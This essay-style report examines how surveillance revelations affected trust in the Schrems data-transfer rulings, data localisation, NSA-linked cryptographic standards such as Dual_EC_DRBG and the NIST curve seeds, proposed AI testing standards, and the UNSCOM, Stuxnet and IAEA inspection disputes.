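Since 1995 the EU has generally prohibited companies from sending personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. The European Commission can declare a country's protection adequate, and companies can then send data there freely. In 2000 it did this for American companies that signed up to the Safe Harbour privacy principles, which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforced.

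A few weeks after the first leaks, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's data protection regulator that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to the United States, where the NSA could read it. The case reached the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which struck down Safe Harbour in October 2015 (*Schrems I*) and its replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2020 (*Schrems II*). As noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) explains, the court objected both to American surveillance law and to the lack of any judicial remedy for Europeans. noyb, a campaign group that Schrems founded, remains a party to the dispute.

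| Agreement | In force | Where Europeans could complain about US surveillance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour | 2000–2015 | Nowhere | Struck down in *Schrems I* |
| Privacy Shield | 2016–2020 | An ombudsperson in the State Department | Struck down in *Schrems II* |
| Data Privacy Framework | Since 2023 | A review court inside the Justice Department | Upheld in 2025, appeal pending |

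The rulings did not stop data transfers, because companies could fall back on standard contractual clauses, contract terms approved by the Commission. *Schrems II* left these valid but required exporters to check whether the law in the destination country allowed the recipient to honour them. The rulings did change American policy. In 2022 President Biden signed an executive order that limited electronic spying on foreigners to what was necessary and proportionate, and created the Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints. Germany's no-spy talks had produced nothing comparable. Companies on both sides of the Atlantic needed a legal way to move data, and European judges, unlike German ministers, did not have to worry about losing American intelligence.

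When the disclosures came, a legal rule that private citizens could invoke had existed for nearly two decades, and Schrems would have had no case without it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which people often link to Snowden, was also under way before the disclosures. The Commission had proposed it in 2012.

In September 2025, the EU's General Court, one level below the Court of Justice, dismissed a challenge to the 2023 framework by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament. The court found that the executive order set clear limits and that several American bodies oversaw the agencies, according to eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*. A commentary in Lawfare suggested that the judgment may be better evidence that Latombe's arguments were weak than that the agreement is strong.

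On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court put new pressure on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework by ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove FTC commissioners at will. EU treaty law requires independent oversight of data protection, and noyb counts 259 places where the European Commission's decision approving the framework relies on the FTC. In July the EU's data protection board asked the Commission to review the framework. EU and US officials quoted in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball 2026) answered that the ruling mainly concerns companies' conduct and leaves government access to data unaffected.

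That answer is reasonable, but it does not address noyb's other objection, which is that the Data Protection Review Court also depends on the president, who can change or revoke the order that created it. Latombe's appeal is before the Court of Justice, and Schrems is preparing a new complaint. More than 3,700 organisations now use the framework, and a third defeat might also be harder to repair than the first two. Joe Jones of the IAPP told Euronews that both sides were eager to negotiate in 2015 and 2020, but warned that Washington might now retaliate (*EU court upholds smooth transfer of data from Europe to US*, 2025).

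### Localisation in Russia and Brazil

Other governments tried to keep data inside their borders through *data localisation*, a legal requirement to store or process data within a country. Russia passed such a law for its citizens' personal data in July 2014, and press reports at the time widely treated it as a reaction to the NSA and GCHQ disclosures.

Brazil came close to doing the same. Its Congress had been considering the Marco Civil, a bill of rights for internet users, since 2011. After the reports about Rousseff and Petrobras, the bill's sponsor added a clause at the president's request. It would have let the government force internet companies, by decree, to store data in Brazil (Chander and Lê, *Data Nationalism*, 2015). Internet companies and some of Rousseff's coalition partners objected, and the government dropped the clause to get the bill passed. The law of April 2014 instead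 applies Brazilian privacy rules to data that companies collect in Brazil, wherever they keep it.

Chander and Lê doubt that foreign spying was the real reason for many of these measures. They argue that storing data locally does little to stop foreign agencies and makes the data easier for the home government to reach. They sum up the danger as "censorship + data localization = total control". Russia fits this description. Its telecoms operators already had to give the security services direct access to their traffic, so moving data from California to Moscow put it within reach of Russian intelligence. Nathalie Maréchal, in the same collection as the German study, treats Russia's control of information at home as part of a foreign policy that aims to restore the country as a major power.

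Some of the rules are also older than the disclosures. In 2010 Taiwan gave officials the power to restrict data exports, and in 2012 Australia barred the transfer of identifiable health records abroad. Chander and Lê found measures in seventeen states and the EU, but they counted anything that specifically burdens the transfer of data abroad, including rules that only require a person's consent. Their count would be smaller under the stricter definition used here. A Google research grant helped pay for the study, and Google had a commercial interest in its conclusion.

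Protectionism is the other suspected motive. Castro and McQuinn argue that surveillance serves as an excuse for rules that favour local firms, and their best evidence comes from China. In January 2015 China adopted rules that forced companies selling equipment to its banks to hand over secret source code and submit to intrusive audits. China had already begun pushing state banks to stop buying from IBM, Oracle and EMC, and the United States had earlier shut out the Chinese equipment maker Huawei over feared backdoors. China suspended the bank rules under American pressure. The dispute over suspect equipment ran in both directions before Snowden and has since spread to AI chips.

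Governments can fear spying and still have other motives for requiring companies to store data locally. Brazil had a stronger grievance than Russia because the NSA had spied on its president, yet it dropped its proposed local-storage requirement when companies objected. Russia kept its data-storage law, which also served the state's interest in control at home. These two cases suggest, but cannot prove, that a revelation is more likely to lead to a lasting rule where a powerful group already wants one.

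Localisation also does not put data beyond the reach of US law if the supplier is American. Amazon began storing data in Germany for its European customers, partly to calm fears of spying, but it remained an American company. The CLOUD Act, a US law passed in 2018, states explicitly that American providers must hand over data under a valid order even when they store it abroad.

### A cable and some lost contracts

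Brazil also pursued a new internet route to Europe. Almost all its internet traffic to Europe passed through the United States, because the one direct cable was old and could carry little more than telephone calls. In February 2014 Rousseff and EU leaders backed a new cable, and the head of Telebras, the state telecoms company, said it could be built without American suppliers. The cable, now called EllaLink, opened in 2021 between Fortaleza and the Portuguese port of Sines.

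The cable between Brazil and Europe took seven years, and by then it had other justifications, such as a faster connection and more capacity for European and Latin American research networks. It protects data only from interception on the route through the United States. It does not protect a Brazilian's email stored on an American company's server, and GCHQ's programme had shown that cables landing in Europe were not safe either.

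Governments could change suppliers more quickly. In June 2014 Germany ended its contracts with Verizon, which had provided telecommunications for government departments, and gave the work to Deutsche Telekom. Steiger and colleagues count this among the few concrete changes in German practice. In December 2013 Brazil chose Saab over Boeing, the frontrunner, for a $4.5 billion fighter contract. Miller notes in *Privacy and Power* that some blamed the disclosures, but Brazil's defence minister cited performance, cost and technology transfer, so it is uncertain how much the disclosures affected the decision.

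Castro and McQuinn list many commercial losses, but the quality of the evidence varies. Cisco's chief executive said the disclosures were a factor in falling sales in China, and the number of Cisco products on a Chinese government purchasing list fell from 60 in 2012 to none in 2014. ServInt, a small hosting company in Virginia, said foreign customers had fallen from 60 percent of its business to nearly 30 percent. The list also includes a $124 million quarterly loss at Salesforce, though a company can lose money for many reasons unrelated to spying. In a survey of British and Canadian businesses, a quarter planned to move data out of the United States, but this is evidence of their intentions in 2014, not of what they did later.

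### The forecast and the market

In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the Washington think tank that published Castro and McQuinn's report, had estimated that American cloud companies would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion in foreign business by 2016. ITIF assumed an eventual loss of about 10 percent of the foreign market to European or Asian rivals for the lower figure and 20 percent for the higher one. In 2015 it said the total would "likely far exceed" its first estimate, because the distrust had spread from cloud services to the whole technology industry. Castro told the news agency AFP that the damage was open-ended, as Lever (2015) reported in *Snowden revelations costly for US tech firms, study says*.

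Europe did not make a lasting shift to its own cloud providers after the Snowden disclosures. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) found that European companies' share of their home market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and then stayed there. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now hold 70 percent. European providers more than tripled their revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold to €61 billion. The two largest, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2 percent each.

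These figures cannot show whether ITIF's estimate was right, because they start after its forecast period ends and ITIF was estimating sales lost compared with what American firms would otherwise have earned. One percent of the European market was worth about €600 million in 2024, so even a small shift in customers could cost billions over several years without being visible in the totals. The figures do contradict the larger fear that foreign customers would abandon American suppliers for good. China is different, since its government wanted to replace foreign equipment with its own and had the means to do so.

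The most likely explanation is that the alternatives were too small. American providers invest about €10 billion in Europe every quarter, which Synergy's chief analyst calls an "impossible hill to climb" for a challenger. France had put €150 million into two domestic cloud companies, Numergy and Cloudwatt. Orange, the French telecoms company, took over Cloudwatt and closed it in 2020. German ministers had said they could not do without American intelligence, and European businesses acted as if they also depended on American computing.

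### European digital sovereignty in 2026

German politicians were calling for "digital sovereignty" in 2014, and the idea has since become EU policy. On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort cloud services for the public sector into four "Union assurance levels" according to how well they protect against foreign control. Member states would decide which level each use requires. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) expects this scheme to be one of the main disputes when Parliament and the member states negotiate the final text.

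The Snowden disclosures are only a distant cause of the proposal. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) traces it to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, a shortage of computing capacity, and American pressure on the EU to weaken its digital rules. Europeans now worry about losing access to American technology as well as being spied on through it. Nine days after the Commission published its plans, a leading American AI model was abruptly suspended, and Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* argues that this did more for the sovereignty cause than any official statement could have.

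The old accusation of protectionism has also returned. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) gives the view of a trade association of technology companies that fears exclusion from the European market. Others think the proposed act is too weak. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) concludes that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo, partly because it treats dependence on foreign suppliers as a matter of information security.

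The proposed conditions for foreign cloud providers still reflect the worry of 2013. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*, a provider from outside the EU would qualify for level 3 only if its government could not use control over the company to get unlawful access to data. Its home country would also need a data protection adequacy decision. For the United States, that decision is the 2023 framework now before the Court of Justice. If the court strikes it down and the condition becomes law, American companies could lose access to some government contracts because of the dispute that Schrems began in 2013.

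## Cryptographic standards after a suspected planted weakness

A government that moves its data to a domestic cloud still has to encrypt it, usually with algorithms from a published standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes many of the most widely used standards, and even countries that distrust the United States use them. Two computers can exchange encrypted messages only if they run the same algorithm, so a state that allowed only its own algorithms would cut its companies off from foreign customers. Specialists in many countries have also spent years trying to break the published algorithms, and few secret national designs get that much scrutiny.

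Very few users can check the mathematics. Software developers could in principle read the research and choose a sound algorithm, as Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) point out in *Dual EC*, but most use what standards bodies recommend. Their confidence in a standard therefore depends on who drafted it and whether they can explain its fixed numbers.

### The constants in Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption keys must be unpredictable. To make them, a computer collects a little physical randomness and stretches it with a pseudorandom generator, which keeps an internal number, its *state*, and updates it at each step. Anyone who learns the state can work out the later outputs. In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four such generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC).

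Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a set of points with a rule for adding them together. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but on a large curve nobody knows a practical way to get from the result back to the number. The standard fixes two points, P and Q. If x( ) means a point's first coordinate, a generator in state s computes

output = x(sQ), without its first 16 bits

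next state = x(sP)

An eavesdropper who sees an output can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and so recover the point sQ. This is normally useless, because nobody can get from sQ to sP without knowing s. But suppose the eavesdropper knows the number d for which P = dQ. Then

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

and the first coordinate of sP is the generator's next state. The eavesdropper can now predict the numbers that the computer will use as secret keys. Some such d always exists. Outsiders cannot calculate it, but whoever chose the points could have picked d first and derived one point from the other.

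In August 2007 Shumow and Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, presented this problem at a cryptography conference in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They did not know d for the official points, so they tested the attack with a Q of their own. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. They said nobody could tell whether the designer knew d, and that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor. That November the security expert Schneier (2007), in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, advised people not to use the generator under any circumstances. NIST kept it, and wrote to Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers.

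NIST had asked about Q three years earlier, in October 2004, when John Kelsey, one of the standard's two named authors, emailed Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key, the kind of secret that opens the backdoor. Q could have been generated by a public procedure instead, but Johnson wrote that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and forbidden him to discuss it publicly. The emails became public in 2014. Kelsey had also noted in a draft where his expertise ran out and asked for help from "the NSA guys".

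According to Kelsey, the NSA said it had generated the points in a secure, classified way and wanted devices that already used them to qualify for federal certification. NIST then added an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but recommended against doing so. Companies could get certified only if they used the official points.

### From warning to withdrawal

On 5 September 2013 *The New York Times*, ProPublica and *The Guardian* used the Snowden documents to report that the NSA had a programme for weakening commercial encryption. The *Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the flaw found in Dual EC in 2007. Dual EC turned out to be in dozens of commercial software libraries, though cryptographers had assumed it was out of use, and the security company RSA had made it the default in one of its own libraries. That December Reuters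 reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made it the default.

NIST immediately advised against using the algorithm. In April 2014 it removed the algorithm from the draft of the revised standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014), and it published the final version of the standard in 2015. The concerns also prompted NIST to review how it develops standards, and it released a draft from that review in February 2014. The algorithm's mathematics had not changed since 2007, but there was new information about the NSA's motives.

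Other researchers can repeat the technical part of the case against the NSA. In 2014 a team that included Bernstein and colleagues put points with a known d into four encryption libraries and recovered the secret keys of web connections. On a 16-processor cluster this took under three seconds for one version of RSA's library and up to three hours for Microsoft's. That May, Richard George, a former NSA technical director, was still saying that nobody had managed it in real life. He also said that the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow, which does not explain the payment to RSA or the instruction to Johnson. Still, d has never become public, and the evidence that the NSA planted the weakness on purpose, though strong, comes from documents and circumstances rather than repeatable experiments.

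### The dispute over Simon and Speck

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards institutes, had also adopted Dual EC. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved a draft ISO standard on random numbers that did not include Dual EC. The American delegation objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement that did include it. ISO published the resulting standard in 2005.

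In 2014 the United States proposed two more NSA designs to ISO, Simon and Speck, which are ciphers for small devices with little computing power. This time the objections came mainly from American allies. Germany and Norway opposed the proposal in the first round of comments, while Russia supported it. An Israeli delegate, Orr Dunkelman, told Reuters "I don't trust the designers", and a German delegate, Christian Wenzel-Benner, asked colleagues how ISO could expect people to trust algorithms from an agency that had recently compromised ISO standards. *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn, 2017) also quotes a British delegate, Chris Mitchell, who supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them but said that trust in American government participants was "now non-existent".

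The delegates also had technical complaints. The designers had published no explanation of their choices, industry had not adopted the ciphers, and similar ones already existed. Even Curtis Dukes, who had run the NSA's defensive division, told Reuters there were legitimate questions about whether anyone needed them. The ciphers might have struggled even without the Snowden leaks, but Dual EC made delegates much less willing to accept gaps in the designers' explanation.

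In 2017 the NSA supplied a paper on the design and dropped the weaker versions. The paper, which mostly cited outside research, put the safety margin (the share of a cipher's scrambling rounds that known attacks do not reach) at 25 percent or more in every case. ISO experts used the paper's own figures to calculate margins as low as 12.5 percent for some versions. The designers replied that readers had mistaken a very conservative estimate for an exact one, and revised it.

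| National ballot | For | Against | Share in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% | Just short of two-thirds |
| August 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% | Passed, but objections remained |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% | Short again |

ISO's rules also require committees to resolve substantial objections, so the August majority did not settle the matter. Delegates asked the NSA's editors whether the agency had known in 2013 of the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of others. The editors refused to answer. The NSA attested in a paper for ISO that it knew of no technique that would let anyone exploit the ciphers, but delegates could not check this. In April 2018, at a meeting in Wuhan, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue and four abstained. The working group said that the ciphers had failed to win enough confidence on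 the information available, and that the decision was not a judgement on their security.

The cancellation covered only ISO's general standard for lightweight ciphers. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* records that ISO published separate standards that November for using Simon and Speck in radio identification tags.

### Crypto AG's customers

Delegates could at least study Simon and Speck, because the NSA had published the full designs. Crypto AG's customers could not do the same with the machines that the CIA and German intelligence had rigged, and their suspicions went unconfirmed for decades. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, as a suspected spy and held him for nine months. *The Baltimore Sun* reported in 1995 that the NSA had rigged the machines, but the company denied it and went on selling. According to the CIA's history of the operation,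 which *The Washington Post* and its partners obtained, Iran resumed its purchases almost immediately after the Bühler affair.

When that history appeared in February 2020, the owners had already broken up the company and sold its business. The history confirmed the suspicion, but too late for most customers to act.

### The unexplained seeds

Not every suspicion of the NSA has been right. Another suspicion concerned the elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000, which help secure much of the web. Each curve has the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, calculated modulo a large prime number, and for nearly every b it is secure as far as anyone knows. NIST's procedure obtained b by feeding an arbitrary number, the *seed*, into a hash function, whose output nobody can choose in advance. This was meant to show that nobody had handpicked b. But someone who secretly knew of a class of weak curves could have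 tried seeds until one produced a weak curve, and the NSA had supplied the seeds without explanation.

The Brainpool group had easily avoided this doubt in 2005 by deriving the seeds for its own curves from the digits of π and e, which nobody could have rigged.

Concern about the NIST curves grew after the Snowden disclosures, as Cook (2026) recounts in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. In 2014 Bernstein emailed Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who had produced the seeds used to generate the curves. Solinas replied that he had hashed a humorous English sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but could not remember the wording or the exact method. In 2019 NIST told Steve Weis, a security engineer who had filed a records request, that it had no documents about the seeds' origin. Solinas died in early 2023, and that October the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered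 a $12,288 bounty for finding the sentence.

In October 2026 a team at Anthropic that included Weis claimed it. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported that the company's AI model had traced the seeds to timestamps. Solinas had misremembered. The NSA had started an ordinary random number generator, drand48, from the computer's clock and tried successive 20-byte outputs until one gave a valid curve. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, came from a run started on 16 August 1997 at 01:52:34 UTC.

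Valsorda (2026) wrote a separate program to check the claim and published it with *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. Six timestamps reproduce ten published seeds, each 160 bits long, which a false explanation could not do by luck. The result also limits how much choice the NSA could have had. Even if the agency could have picked any of the about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves each one produced, it would have had about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. The most detailed proposal for how it might have rigged the curves needed 70 bits, or about a trillion times as many options.

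The same six timestamps yield 21 valid seeds, but only ten were published, and Valsorda found no good reason why the others are missing. A weakness common enough to turn up among a billion curves remains logically possible, though it would have had to go unnoticed through more than 25 years of public research.

The damage done by the doubt is hard to estimate. Cook writes that it held back adoption of the curves, while Valsorda writes that practitioners had no serious concerns even before the discovery. They may both be right, since rumours can put off people who cannot judge the mathematics. Some doubts also suited competitors. Bernstein designed a competitor to the NIST curves, and Koblitz and Menezes (2015) recall in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* that supporters of the RSA signature system claimed in the 1990s that the NSA had put a backdoor in a rival design.

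To a non-specialist in 2014, Dual EC and the NIST curves would have looked much alike, since both were American standards containing unexplained numbers from the NSA. A specialist could see that Dual EC's hidden number provably existed and the only question was who knew it, whereas rigging the curves would have required a weakness that nobody had ever found.

### Shared tests for AI models

A standard for testing AI models would contain many choices that outsiders cannot easily judge, such as which questions to ask, which software marks the answers, and what score counts as dangerous. If one state's experts made most of these choices, others could reasonably wonder whether that state's companies had trained on the questions or whether the thresholds favoured their models. An unexplained threshold might be innocent, as the curve seeds may have been, but the experts' assurances would not prove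 it.

The easiest protection is to record how each choice is made as it happens, in enough detail for a rival's experts to repeat it. Solinas's account was wrong, although he was apparently sincere. Letting each country generate its own test questions by a public method would also help, provided that results from those questions count equally. That condition matters because the Dual EC appendix offered users a choice that the certification rules took away.

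AI testers cannot publish everything, however. Questions that measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may be dangerous to release, so tests involve the same trade-off between transparency and security as inspections. Testers could still publish their method for writing the questions and answer direct questions about any weaknesses they know of in the test. The NSA's refusal to answer such questions about its Simon and Speck ciphers contributed to their rejection, although nobody had broken either one.

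There is also less time to resolve suspicions about an AI test, because the test can become obsolete within months as models improve. The NIST curves remained useful throughout the quarter-century it took to clear them, but a suspicion about an AI test that takes even two years to resolve could outlast the test.

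## Inspectors suspected of spying: Iraq, Stuxnet and Iran

The delegates who distrusted the NSA's ciphers could vote them down without losing anything. A government that distrusts its inspectors has a harder problem, because the inspectors are already inside its buildings, and what they see could help an enemy bomb the country or overthrow its rulers. Iraq accused UNSCOM of spying in the 1990s, and Iran accuses the IAEA of it today.

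### How UNSCOM worked

The Security Council created UNSCOM in April 1991, in the resolution that set the terms for ending the Gulf War. Iraq had to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. UNSCOM had to check the declaration, supervise the destruction of the weapons, and then monitor Iraqi industry in case Iraq tried to rebuild them. The IAEA had the same job for nuclear work. Until both had finished, Iraq could not freely sell its oil.

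UNSCOM had a small staff in New York and borrowed most of its inspectors from governments, which usually kept paying them. It had no intelligence service, so the United States lent it a U-2 reconnaissance plane and several governments passed it tips. From 1994 a centre in Baghdad used cameras and sensors to monitor factories and laboratories that Iraq could have converted to weapons work.

UNSCOM did well with the weapons Iraq admitted having, overseeing the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent. But Iraq hid its biological weapons programme for four years. UNSCOM found that Iraq had imported far more growth medium for bacteria than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents. The next month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq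 expected him to talk, so it handed over a large store of documents and admitted loading the agents into bombs and missile warheads.

These events convinced UNSCOM that Iraq had an organisation whose job was to hide things, and from 1996 it investigated that organisation directly. Inspectors arrived at sites without warning and used radio scanners to record what the guards said to one another. The investigation pointed to the Special Security Organisation and the Special Republican Guard, which also protected Saddam. UNSCOM could not decode the recordings itself, so it relied on friendly governments, mainly the United States, Britain and Israel.

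### The press reports and the December 1998 strikes

On 6 January 1999 *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used this eavesdropping for its own purposes. The US government was by then openly trying to remove Saddam, and Congress had passed a law in October 1998 to fund his opponents. American officials replied that UNSCOM had asked for the help and that anything they learned about Saddam's security was a by-product. In March the *Post* reported on antennas hidden in UNSCOM's video equipment. This report was more damaging, because UNSCOM had at least requested the earlier eavesdropping, although it lost control of the results.

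The timing made the reports more damaging. On 15 December 1998 UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, had told the Security Council that Iraq was not cooperating as it had promised. American and British forces began four nights of strikes the next day. William Arkin, a military analyst, wrote in the *Post* that only 13 of about 100 targets had to do with chemical or biological weapons or missiles, while 49 were parts of the regime itself, such as palaces, secret police and guard units. UNSCOM had been listening to these same organisations. It is unclear from the public record how much its findings helped planners choose the targets, but Iraq understandably thought they had.

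Iraq already believed most of what was in the reports. It had expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors as spies in November 1997, more than a year before the reports appeared. The reports mattered more to governments that had defended the commission or were undecided about it, because they could no longer dismiss Iraq's complaint as an excuse. Russia had already wanted Butler gone, and he left when his contract ended in mid-1999.

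In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), with Russia, France and China abstaining. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees, so governments no longer paid them. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to trade inspection findings for it. These rules dealt with the main weakness the press had exposed, yet Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years. It let the inspectors in in November 2002, when the United States was preparing to invade.

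UNMOVIC then carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites, including presidential sites, in under four months. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and had Iraq destroy many of them, but it found no evidence that Iraq had revived its banned weapons programmes. The United States and its allies invaded anyway in March 2003. Better rules may have made UNMOVIC's findings more reliable, but Iraq let the inspectors in because of the threat of invasion.

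### Was Iraq protecting Saddam or hiding weapons?

Coe and Vaynman, drawing heavily on work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors because it feared for the regime's survival. The United States was encouraging coups and uprisings in Iraq, and the CIA had placed people in inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with plotters. Saddam's many palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had good reason to visit them. But he also lived in them, and a visit could reveal how his guards protected him. Inspecting the Special Security Organisation posed the same problem, because it both hid weapons programmes and protected Saddam.

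The two main pieces of evidence are that almost every visit Iraq obstructed involved a site of this kind, and that captured audiotapes record Saddam and senior officials discussing whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

The obvious objection to the regime-security account is Iraq's record of deception. Iraq lied about its biological programme until 1995, and the Special Security Organisation helped with the concealment, which is enough to explain the obstruction in those years. The regime-security account is more useful from 1996, when Iraq had suspended its programmes but still turned inspectors away. The list of obstructed sites can't decide between the two explanations, because guards would have blocked the same sites whether they were protecting documents or Saddam. The tapes are better evidence because the speakers were not trying to persuade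 outsiders.

Another explanation is that Saddam was bluffing about having weapons. After his capture, he told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about American retaliation for keeping inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman think that investigators who accepted this misread him. A bluff would explain why Iraq was vague about its weapons, but not why inspectors had trouble mainly at palaces and security offices. Saddam was also speaking as a prisoner who wanted to look like Iraq's defender. Still, he could have feared both Iran and spying by the inspectors.

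Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of Iraq's nuclear programme, describes a third possibility, which she calls the cheater's dilemma. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many weapons without inspectors present, and later could not prove it had done so. Each confession showed that the previous declaration was false, so officials had reason to fear that telling the truth would bring more inspections instead of an end to sanctions. Iraq's early deception made its later, more truthful statements hard to believe, even where Saddam's safety was not at stake.

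Iraq also had reason to doubt that it would gain anything by cooperating fully. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, rejected the argument that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. Inspections could have shown that Iraq had disarmed, but by 1998 the American aim was a different government in Baghdad. Coe and Vaynman's conclusion that the war would not have happened without the transparency–security trade-off is therefore too strong. Their evidence does support the narrower conclusion that American officials misread Iraq's obstruction. In 2002 American intelligence agencies based their judgement that Iraq still had weapons programmes almost entirely on presumption, because Iraq had hidden things so well before.

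### Stuxnet and the published counts

Stuxnet, a computer worm that a Belarusian security firm discovered in June 2010, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz without anyone needing to enter it as an inspector. It used four zero-days (software flaws unknown to the vendor) and spread through Windows computers until it reached the industrial controllers that ran the plant's centrifuges, the machines that separate the type of uranium useful for reactors and bombs. It made the centrifuges run at damaging speeds while showing the operators normal readings. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built the worm together. Neither government has officially acknowledged this.

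IAEA inspectors visited Natanz regularly to account for its uranium, and the agency's quarterly reports listed how many centrifuges Iran had installed and how many it was feeding with uranium. The reports were confidential but reached the press almost at once. The number of machines in use fell from 4,920 in May 2009 to 3,772 in January 2010, although Iran was installing more. Inspectors also noticed that Iran had disconnected whole groups of machines. In December 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, used these figures to estimate that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed. Researchers found that part of Stuxnet's code was written for groups of 164 machines, the size of Iran's centrifuge groups, and six such groups make 984 machines, close to the institute's estimate.

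The estimate is uncertain because Iran's early centrifuges often broke on their own, and the counts don't separate those failures from the ones Stuxnet caused. The damage also didn't stop the plant, whose output of enriched uranium rose in 2010. The inspectors did nothing improper. Their ordinary reports were meant to reassure other states about Iran, but anyone who had planned the attack could also use them to get a fair idea of how it was going and decide whether to try again.

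### Iran's cooperation before and after Stuxnet

Iran's disputes with the IAEA began before Stuxnet. In February 2003 the agency confirmed that Iran was secretly building the Natanz plant, after foreign intelligence services had told it where to look. That October Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would sign an Additional Protocol, the stricter inspection agreement the IAEA introduced after its failure in Iraq. *Iran and the Evolution of Safeguards* (Hibbs 2015) explains that Iran signed in December to avoid a report to the Security Council. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily and never ratified it.

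The inspectors learned a lot in the next two years. In 2004 they used their wider access at military and civilian sites, and between June and September alone they visited six locations connected with enrichment, plutonium and other work. The biggest disclosures came from Iran's own admissions that it had misled the agency. After the European deal collapsed, the IAEA's board asked in February 2006 for Iran to be reported to the Security Council, and Iran stopped applying the protocol. Findlay (2024), in *Iran and Nuclear Verification*, suggests that Iran was also alarmed by how much the protocol had revealed.

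Stuxnet cannot have caused this decision, because nobody discovered the worm until four years later. Iran had also refused 38 inspectors in the four years before 2010, mostly because of their nationality.

After 2010 Iranian officials criticised the agency much more harshly. Attackers killed four Iranian nuclear scientists between January 2010 and January 2012, and Iran suspected that the IAEA had leaked names. Fereydoon Abbasi, who survived a car bomb in November 2010, became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. In September 2012 he told the IAEA's annual conference that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the agency. He said that explosives had cut the power lines to the underground enrichment plant at Fordow the month before, and that inspectors had asked for an unannounced visit the next day. He offered no proof that the inspectors were connected to the sabotage.

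Yet Iran kept admitting inspectors to its declared sites. According to Hibbs, the IAEA had comparatively little difficulty after 2005 confirming that all of Iran's declared material was accounted for. By 2012 the agency was spending more than €12 million a year on verification in Iran, more than in any other country except Japan.

In July 2015 Iran went much further, agreeing with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. It would apply the Additional Protocol again, accept 130 to 150 inspectors, give them long-term visas and let them into its main enrichment sites every day if they asked. The IAEA could install instruments that measured enrichment continuously, and seals that reported any tampering to inspectors in real time. Findlay writes that "the wonder is that Iran ever accepted such measures".

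Iran could accept closer inspection under the 2015 nuclear deal partly because the deal protected some of its secrets. Iran refused "anytime, anywhere" inspections, and the agreement set out a procedure for settling disputes over access to undeclared sites. The deal also offered Iran training to protect its nuclear sites against sabotage, even though the United States, one of the other parties, was widely believed to have helped sabotage them. But the main reason Iran accepted closer inspection, five years after Stuxnet was discovered, was the lifting of sanctions that were badly hurting its economy.

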